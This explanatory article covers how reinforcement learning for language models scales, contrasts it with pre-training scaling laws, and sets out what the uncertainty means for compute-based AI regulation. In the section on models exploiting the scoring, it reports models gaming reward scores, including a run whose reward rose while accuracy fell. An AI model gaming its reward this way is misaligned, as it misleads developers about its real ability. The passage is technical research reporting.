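# Uncertainty about how reinforcement learning scales, and what it does to AI policy forecasts

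## What reinforcement learning adds to training, and why policy forecasts depend on it

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. For years RL was mostly a finishing step that made models helpful and polite. Its role grew in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then RL has driven much of the progress in mathematics, programming and long computer tasks.

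Researchers understand pre-training much better than reinforcement learning. With pre-training, they can run small experiments, fit a curve, and work out in advance how well a model thousands of times more expensive will predict text. Nobody has an equally trusted curve for reinforcement learning. This is a problem for governments as well as engineers, because much of the thinking about AI regulation starts from an estimate of how much computing power a dangerous model would need and who could supply it.

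### Pre-training and its scaling laws

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Pre-training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A large run does this for trillions of tokens.

Loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, and lower is better. It is the average of −log p over many tokens of text that the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Perplexity, for which lower is also better, is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each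 time.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training grows. Each doubling reduces the loss by roughly the same percentage; doubling the parameters, for instance, reduced it by about 5%. The pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) hardly mattered. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

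The best-known version is two years younger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because real text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People usually call the result the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test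 it.

Each training token takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. Running the model forwards takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the correction to the weights takes about four. Total training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With C fixed, a bigger model must be trained on less text, and the loss formula gives the best split between the two.

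The 2022 paper overturned the 2020 one on how to split compute between model size and text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the weights smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run and read off losses partway through. A model in the middle of a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so these readings made short training look less effective than it is. Many of the 2020 models also had under 100 million parameters, and the best split at that size is a poor guide to the best split for larger models.

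As a direct test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

Even then, the constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and could not reproduce the fit. The software that Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the constants had stopped too early, and rounding in the published values added to the error. The original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected fit (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) implies about 20. With the corrected constants at full precision, Gopher's penalties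 are about 0.05 for size and 0.13 for text, and Chinchilla's are about 0.08 for each. The total loss falls from 2.00 for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla with the same compute.

The most trusted scaling law in the field needed two corrections in four years. It survived them because small pre-training runs are cheap enough to repeat by the hundred, and because the errors were in the details of the fit, while the smooth curve held up. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) still reports that the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well but becomes less accurate as the compute gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted.

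The best-known successful forecast across such a gap is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results, and the final loss fell on the curve. OpenAI also tried to predict a measure closer to usefulness, the share of attempts that would succeed on a set of Python programming problems. These predictions were mostly accurate, though OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. Other abilities changed less regularly with scale. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, models had been getting worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

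Loss is easier to predict than ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. He considers this measure the best summary of the underlying progress, but concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

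### One step of reinforcement learning

RL starts from the base model, which is the model that pre-training produces. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup for mathematics problems that is simple enough to follow through one full step.

The training system draws 48 problems from a large collection, and the model writes 16 attempts, or rollouts, for each one. Each rollout can use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. The rollouts differ because the system picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. A program then checks the final answers and scores each rollout, in the simplest scheme with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A score that a program can compute this way is called a verifiable reward.

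Next the system compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. A rollout's "advantage" is its score minus the average score. If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has an advantage of -0.25. (In practice the system usually also divides the advantage by the spread of the scores.) The update to the weights raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with a cap on how much any single step can count. Then the system draws 48 more problems, and the updated model attempts those. One group of chips, the generators, produces the rollouts, and another, the trainers, updates the weights. The longest run that Khatri and colleagues report for a model of 8 billion parameters took 7,400 such steps.

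During this loop, no one shows the model how to solve a problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, stressed this in an early account of R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct final answers, whether or not the steps in between were sensible. The model still came to write long chains of reasoning, because attempts with such chains succeeded more often.

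The model can therefore learn only from differences among its own attempts. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training material also changes as the model does, whereas the text for a pre-training run is collected before the run begins. This is one reason RL is harder to predict than pre-training.

An RL environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring the outcome. The task could be a mathematics problem, or it could be a faulty program that the model must repair using a command line, scored by whether the program then passes a set of tests. Epoch AI expected RL to work best where results are easy to check, as with formal proofs, and to struggle with work such as video editing, where judging a single decision takes time and expertise.

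RL played a much smaller role in GPT-4. OpenAI scored the model's outputs using human preferences, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found that the base model and the finished one did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore consider only pre-training and leave out little that mattered.

### From compute to policy

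Policy forecasts rely on a chain of inferences that starts from pre-training's predictability. More training compute makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Large amounts of compute require buildings, power lines and a great deal of money, so a government can find out who has that compute and regulate them.

This reasoning is attractive because compute is one of the few things about AI that an outsider can count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that fairly authoritative methods for measuring training compute exist, that a developer can estimate the figure before building the model, and that whoever runs or monitors the data centre can check it. A rule based on compute also applies to few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny,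 and says that only a few companies can manage a frontier training run, each once or twice a year.

The inference from capability to harm was always the weakest part of the case for compute thresholds. A model's danger depends on who can get hold of it and what they do with it, and the California report criticises training compute for leaving this out. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no agreement in the literature. Some researchers favour compute thresholds, others think they are a poor proxy for risk, and others would accept them only alongside more direct measures. Algorithms also improve steadily, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold from time to time. RL is harder to deal with because it raises doubts about what training compute measures.

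Part of the uncertainty is about how much compute RL will use. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, took 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues, and Epoch AI put the cost of R1's RL phase at about $1 million. If RL stays that small, the size of the pre-training run remains a good guide to total training compute. But Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. At that rate, RL could soon make up a large share of the total, and forecasters have no trusted formula for how much RL a given ability requires. Regulators have a problem even if RL needs little compute, because anyone who already has a good base model could then add a dangerous skill without a training run large enough to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges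 this problem. Its proposals concentrate on large pre-training runs, which are the easiest to monitor, in the hope that dangerous AI can't be developed without them.

Pre-training loss, which scaling laws predict well, does not depend on the RL stage, as Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Two models can therefore have the same loss and very different abilities. OpenAI's published figures seem to include an example. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the shift to reasoning models and from post-training (the work done on a model after pre-training, mainly RL). The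 comparison is rough, because a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the scores. Still, a forecaster relying on pre-training loss would have expected almost no progress during a period when the models improved a great deal.

The last doubt is about where the compute is located. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and whatever people can train below the threshold stays harmless. The first condition depends partly on engineering. In pre-training, chips have to exchange updates several times a second, so companies put them all in one very large building when they can.

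*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in March 2025 by the AI policy publication Transformer, considers whether companies could train frontier models without gathering their chips at one site, and whether governments would lose sight of them if they did. ("Decentralized" here mainly means one company training across several of its own sites, which is more precisely called distributed training.) The article is mostly reassuring. Two specialists in compute governance, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, thought the fears were overstated. According to the article, only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, however many sites they spread it over, and the fibre-optic cables between the sites would be hard to hide. But it adds that RL needs fewer updates between chips, so it might not require the huge buildings or the cables.

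Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI who had helped correct the Chinchilla constants, urged caution. "We don't know about this new paradigm of RL," he told Transformer. "It is something we don't understand as well."

Erdil's remark compares RL with pre-training, and the comparison was fair at the time. Researchers had been publishing scaling laws for pre-training for five years, while the first reasoning models were about six months old. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues still wrote that the method of scaling RL "remains more art than science", in a paper intended to change that. The rest of this reference is about how far Erdil's remark still holds at the end of 2026.

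## Why a reinforcement-learning run is harder to predict than a pre-training run

In a pre-training run, a model predicts the next token trillions of times on a fixed body of text, and averaging over so many tokens leaves little random variation in the loss curve. An RL run lacks this regularity. Some of the unpredictability is inherent in learning from scored attempts. The rest came from the algorithms and software used in the first large runs, and researchers have reduced it considerably since 2025.

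### The model produces its own training data

The training material in RL changes along with the model, so small preferences can reinforce themselves. Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a type of problem and slightly favours one. It tries that one more often, earns more rewards with it and comes to favour it more. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and argues that it gets worse in long runs, because successes come to outnumber the failures that would counteract it.

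What the model practises can also change abruptly. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening at Google DeepMind with small game-playing networks, not language models. The networks played Craftax, a game where players explore, fight and collect things. The larger of two networks did better with 10^14 FLOP of training, the smaller did better with three times as much, and the larger led again at 10^15 FLOP.

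Zheng and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain this. At first the networks scored mainly by fighting enemies. Then they learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more points, and they stopped fighting because entering the first dungeon doesn't require it. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, so the larger network had no advantage, while the smaller one saw more of the game for the same compute. The success rates for the two skills fit this explanation. A forecaster with results from only the two lower budgets would have concluded that larger networks fall behind as training increases. A language model can't drop a subject this way during pre-training, because it keeps training on text about that subject.

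### One score for a whole attempt

Pre-training grades the model on every token, while RL often grades it only once per rollout. In the mathematics setup that Khatri and colleagues used, each update is based on 768 rollouts, which together contain up to 11 million tokens. The only outside information about these rollouts is whether each one was right or wrong.

This sparseness makes progress harder to measure, because fewer and coarser scores produce a noisier curve, but it may well help the model learn. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks it is part of why RL works. He argued in a September 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model copying worked solutions has to match every token, including many that don't matter, whereas a verdict of right or wrong carries only the information that matters. *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from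 recursive self-improvement?"), by Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦), recounts the conversation in Chinese.

A pass rate also can't exceed 100%, and it will level off below that if some tasks are faulty or too hard for the model. A steep early rise therefore has to flatten eventually, but it is hard to tell from the early points where. Pre-training loss has a limit too (the E in the Chinchilla law), but it approaches that limit slowly and regularly enough that the fitted curve is useful long before the loss gets there.

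Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and its designers choose what that reward measures, whereas loss means the same thing in every pre-training run that uses the same text and the same tokens. One common scheme, which Khatri and colleagues tested, takes points off correct answers that run too long. The penalty starts above 12,000 tokens and grows to half a point at 13,000 and a full point at 14,000. A model trained this way can raise its reward by writing shorter answers, without solving more problems. Game scores have the same weakness, and Zheng and colleagues found theirs so uneven that they ranked the trained networks against one another before fitting their main performance curves.

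A smooth curve can hide sudden jumps on individual tasks. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, suggested in the same conversation that a model may go from solving a task 0.5% of the time to solving it 90% of the time in something like a phase transition. The average over dozens of such tasks, each jumping at a different moment, looks like steady progress. With 50 tasks, each jump moves the average by less than two percentage points.

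O'Neill made this suggestion in conversation, and Zhang reports no data for it. If it is right, a reliable forecast of average performance would not help a regulator who needs to know when one dangerous skill will arrive. Pre-training has a version of this problem too, as OpenAI found when it tried to forecast GPT-4's results on particular tasks. RL has a simple mechanism that could produce such jumps.

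### No learning without both successes and failures

Many recipes for RL on language models start from a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It calculates the advantage of each rollout like this:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts on the same problem, std is the standard deviation of their scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and one rollout in 16 succeeds, the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. But the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 rollouts get the same score.

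How often that happens depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all 16 succeed with probability p^16 and all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)^16. The chance of learning nothing is the sum of the two. The table gives this chance for 16 attempts and for 64.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | No signal from 16 attempts | No signal from 64 attempts |
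|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 85% | 53% |

A problem that the model solves one time in ten yields a training signal about 50 times as often as one it solves one time in a thousand. Very easy problems, like very hard ones, rarely yield a signal. As the model improves during training, some problems become too easy to be useful, and others that were too hard may become useful.

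This makes sudden progress on a single task plausible. In the setup of Khatri and colleagues, one pass through the problem collection takes about 1,000 updates and gives each problem 16 attempts. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, it would need about 60 passes, on average, to solve it once. Until then, the model learns nothing from the compute used on that problem. After that, each success makes the next more likely. The wait can be much shorter if training on other problems helps with this one, but nobody has a formula for how much it will help.

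The starting model and the choice of tasks largely determine whether the model learns anything from the compute used for RL. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested the effect of the starting model by applying RL to copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points as it was trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18% in the best of four runs. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL added 5% to 10% at each stage but never caught up with training on worked solutions. The method, model and type of reward were the same for both problem sets, but they differed in how often the model could stumble on a right answer.

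The same researchers tried to get more signal by sampling more attempts per problem. By the arithmetic above, 64 attempts at a one-in-a-hundred problem give a mixed result about ten times as often as 5 attempts do, but they use about 13 times as much compute. The experimental results were consistent with this. Early in training, 5 attempts per problem gave more progress per FLOP than 64, and both settings ended at similar scores.

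Choosing better tasks did more: Khatri and colleagues got a higher fitted asymptote when they left out of the calculation any problem on which every attempt got the same score, and again when they permanently removed any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time. At the other extreme, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from RL experiments on one or a few chips, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that could not learn to repair faults in complete software projects. After several changes the training was stable, but the model still wasn't learning, so Verma switched to training it with guidance from a stronger model.

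Millidge estimated that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text, between pre-training and RL, already takes a model about 80% of the way to the final result. If that is roughly right, published gains from RL depend heavily on what the developer did just before it, and two runs with equal RL compute may differ greatly. A levelling curve is also hard to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or may only have run out of problems at its level.

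### Models that exploit the scoring

A reward is a stand-in for what the designers want, and RL pushes the model towards anything that raises the reward. RL from human feedback scores answers with a second model, trained to predict which answers people will like. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this score "just a vibe check" and wrote that developers could not run the method for long because language models quickly learn to game the score.

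Verifiable rewards were a large improvement, because a program that compares an answer with the known solution is harder to fool. But the scores for more complicated tasks usually combine several components, and a model can exploit each of them. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching for information, and gave it a reward with five components. The book describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the run would have looked very healthy to anyone watching only the reward. Verma addressed this kind of exploitation by making the reward depend on correctness, so that a model could not earn it by behaving well in other respects while giving a wrong answer.

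Reward can also rise with little gain in ability even when the model isn't exploiting a flaw in the reward. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied how many updates they made from each batch of rollouts. More updates gave higher rewards on the training problems, but accuracy on new mathematics problems improved by less than one percentage point.

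Better scoring rules and separate tests reduce this problem, and careful developers use both. They can't remove it, because no scoring rule captures everything its designers care about, and that gap matters more as a run improves the score. A scaling law fitted to RL reward might therefore perfectly predict the reward at ten times the compute without accurately predicting what the model can do.

### Entropy collapse

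Entropy collapse, rounding errors and unstable runs are easier to fix. They come largely from particular algorithms and software, and researchers have made real progress on all of them.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. For a single token it is −Σ p·log p, taken over every token that could come next. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. RL needs some spread because a model can't earn a reward with an approach it never tries.

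Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a model's entropy, the spread of its output probabilities, collapses early in RL unless researchers intervene to preserve it. They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 updates each. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 updates. By update 800, a third of the way through training, the models had made over 93% of their gains.

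Their theory explains the fall. For a simplified model, the change in entropy from one update is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), π(a)·A(a))

where π(a) is the probability of choosing a, A(a) is its advantage, η is the size of the update and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities rise and fall together. Rewarding a choice that was already likely narrows the spread. Rewarding an unlikely one widens it. Since a decent model is usually more confident when it is right, most rewards go to likely choices and the spread narrows.

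Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula that links entropy to results:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is the score on held-out problems, H is the average entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Because exp(H) is the effective number of options, the formula means that the score rises linearly as that number falls. When the entropy reaches zero, one option is left and the score stops rising at b − a. Cui and colleagues estimated the constants from the first 36 updates and predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

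For a while this looked like a scaling law for RL, with a ceiling one could calculate in advance. Cui and colleagues were more cautious, noting that other teams had seen different patterns. They attributed the ceiling to the loss of entropy, which they thought they could prevent, rather than to RL itself.

Later work has mostly supported that caution. Jin and colleagues trained a mathematics model with an automatic control that kept its entropy near the starting level. If the formula held in general, the model's score should have stayed near its starting level too. Instead, the model kept improving on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and overtook a model trained without the control. The formula also implies a strong negative correlation between entropy and accuracy during training on every test. Jin and colleagues found one on a set of programming problems (−0.89), but practically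 none on AIME 2025 (0.05) and a positive one on a test of following instructions (0.63). *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) still presents the relation between entropy and score as an established finding.

Khatri and colleagues found a similar result with much more compute. Entropy changed in almost the same way in two of their runs, which used different numbers of rollouts per update, but the run with more rollouts did much better on outside tests.

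By 2026 researchers were deliberately controlling entropy. Li and colleagues discard some of the successful rollouts when entropy is too low and some of the failed ones when it is too high. Models trained this way kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off, and a model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion trained without the method. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that the path of entropy through a run is a better indicator of the result than its final value. *STARE* (2026) reports thousands of stable updates on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

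The formula of Cui and colleagues therefore seems to describe what happens when nobody manages entropy. The ceiling was real in those runs, but it came from the training recipe. A forecaster who took it as a limit on RL in mid-2025 would have been too pessimistic within months. The evidence against such a limit comes from open models of modest size, mainly on mathematics and programming, so it doesn't show how well the methods work at the frontier. Finished models also still show some loss of variety. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the September conversation that models trained with RL keep using the same themes and character names when they write fiction.

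### Rounding errors between generator and trainer

The generators and the trainers hold copies of the same model, but the generators run software built to write text quickly, while the trainers run software built to calculate updates. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

Small rounding errors rarely matter in pre-training. In RL, the update depends on a token's probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the generator that wrote it. This ratio is meant to correct for changes in the weights since the rollout, but rounding errors also alter it, so the update corrects for them as if the weights had changed.

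Khatri and colleagues found that numerical precision can change the predicted limit of an RL run. They calculated the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, with 32-bit numbers instead of less precise ones. With the same model and problems, the predicted limit rose from 52% of held-out problems solved to 61%. The lower figure understated what RL could do for this model because of rounding errors.

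Petrenko and colleagues worked out one way that rounding biases the ratio. Common training software stores the logarithms of the probabilities in a very coarse 16-bit format called BF16. Near −5, for example, it can only represent values in steps of 1/32. The rounding errors go up and down equally often, but because the ratio is an exponential, an upward error raises it more than an equal downward error lowers it. An error of +0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.105 and an error of −0.1 multiplies it by 0.905, so the average is 1.005, which is slightly too high.

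That small bias interacts with the cap on how far a single update may move a token's probability. Because the ratios look larger than they are, the cap stops increases too early and decreases too late. Unlikely but promising tokens gain less probability than they should, and entropy collapses faster. By correcting the numerical errors, without any new method of controlling entropy, Petrenko and colleagues achieved what was then the best published result on AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated everyday apps. Their model completed 79% of the standard tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

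These repairs take little effort once a team knows about them, but their effects are hard to forecast because they depend on everything else in the recipe. In the final recipe of Khatri and colleagues, going back to lower precision made little difference to the model with 8 billion parameters, apparently because other choices had already made training more robust. It mattered again on a larger model, which was a mixture of experts. Such models send each token through only some parts of the network, and this gives them an additional weakness. In a case Verma traced, a compressed copy of a model, used to produce rollouts faster, sent tokens to different experts than the original would have.

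### Runs that differ and runs that break down

Repeating a run with different random choices gives a different result. Khatri and colleagues ran their most stable recipe three times, found that the fitted asymptotes varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and took 0.02 as the margin of error. The effect of numerical precision was more than four times that margin, which is large enough to confirm it, but many of the smaller differences between recipes fall within the margin. Three runs are very few for estimating a margin of error, and the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip), was done only once.

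When the starting model is weaker, runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices) can have drastically different results. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* found that between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pre-training, some seeds improved the model greatly and others not at all. The paper compared a good run with a bad one at 4 billion tokens. Their rewards during training were almost identical, and only tests on other problems showed which run had worked. The problem went away after about 10 billion tokens.

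Some runs break down. Khatri and colleagues found that trouble often began when rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. At their usual batch size, once 10% to 15% of rollouts ended this way, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. Their original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. One alternative algorithm sometimes failed in the middle of training for reasons they never found. They could resume from a saved copy with the smaller model, but with the larger one the failures returned.

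The final recipe largely avoided this. On the smaller model, fewer than 5% of rollouts hit the limit for more than 90% of training. Still, a short test can't show that a recipe will stay stable over a long run, so a forecast has to include some chance that training won't go smoothly.

Part of the apparent disagreement between runs comes from poor measurement. Verma compared several models on 36 test questions and found that their ranking changed when the test grew to 500. This is to be expected, because the standard error for a model that gets half the answers right is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500. Many published comparisons rely on the AIME, which has 30 problems a year, although researchers usually reduce the noise by letting the model attempt each problem many times.

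### What only the laboratories know

Almost all of this evidence comes from universities, individuals and the few company teams that publish, while the largest RL runs take place elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it had trained o1 when it introduced the model. Other laboratories describe parts of their recipes but keep most of their training curves private, including those from failed runs. Verma describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked.

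A laboratory that has made hundreds of RL runs on its own models may therefore have fitted curves that it trusts. It would know how much results vary between runs, which tasks its models can learn from and how often training breaks down. Outsiders see a finished model every few months and have to guess at the rest. Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, a summary of a podcast interview with Ashvin Nair of the coding company Cursor, describes progress as looking like a steady accumulation of small improvements from inside the large laboratories and like a series of leaps from outside. A summary of an interview is weak evidence, but one would expect this difference when companies release models at intervals, and a leap between two releases doesn't prove that there was a leap during training.

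Governments could reduce this part of the uncertainty without any new science by asking for the curves, but it is hard to say how much that would help. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel told his three guests that they could speak on the record because they worked at fairly open companies. Schulman, who had led the work on RL from human feedback that produced ChatGPT, did not claim to have a reliable way of predicting what RL will teach a model. He said that training on a task improves performance on that task, but that the most important advances have come from skills carrying over to tasks nobody trained for, and that it is hard to know in advance when that will happen.

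## What fitted scaling curves for reinforcement learning can predict

Researchers have had some success predicting how far one model's pass rate on one kind of task will rise if its RL run continues, but nobody can yet predict which new skills a given amount of RL will teach a model. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues showed that a curve fitted to the first part of a run could accurately predict the rest, and several teams built on their work in 2026.

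For language models, most of the forecasts that have been tested extend to only two or three times the compute covered by the data they were fitted to. Policy forecasts usually have to extend much further, where two curves that fit the same data equally well can give very different predictions.

### The ScaleRL formula

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a language model of 8 billion parameters. They combined the methods that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and described the progress of each run with this formula:

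R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours of RL, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain from R0 to A. B determines how abruptly the pass rate rises. Going from 10% of the gain to 90% takes 81 times as much compute when B = 1, and nine times as much when B = 2. The curve is S-shaped when C is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

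The constants below come from four of the larger runs.

| Run | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

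The team paused training every 100 updates and had the model attempt 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and less regularly. To fit the curve, they tried many combinations of A and Cmid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

The main test used the run with 2,048 rollouts per update. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the pass rate followed the extended curve closely. The same method worked on Scout, where they fitted the curve to the data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and the run continued to 45,000.

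They also tried a power law, the kind of formula that works for pre-training. Fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the asymptote dropped to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute, so a power law can also give the right asymptote, but only when fitted to data from late in the run.

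This is good evidence that the S-curve describes the end of a run well, but weaker evidence that early results can predict the end. According to the published constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Even if it had started from a pass rate of zero, the second half of the run would have added only about three percentage points. The Scout forecast also began late, at about 90% of the gain. A harder test would stop the fit before Cmid, while the curve is still getting steeper, and predict where it levels off.

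### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to compare recipes without running each one to the end. A recipe with a higher A will eventually perform better, even if it starts slowly. Because the fitted A varied somewhat between identical runs, they treated differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

In their early comparisons, several choices changed A by more than that. Numerical precision and the rule that turns advantages into changes to the weights had the largest effects. Two newer rules, CISPO and GSPO, reached a much higher asymptote than the popular DAPO rule. As the team loosened DAPO's cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability, the asymptote rose and then fell. Other choices, such as how to average over rollouts of different lengths, mostly changed how fast the model improved.

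The results were different when the team started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Every variant had about the same asymptote, including those with the DAPO rule or lower precision. The variants differed mostly in how fast they approached it. With DAPO, for example, B was 1.77 instead of 2.01.

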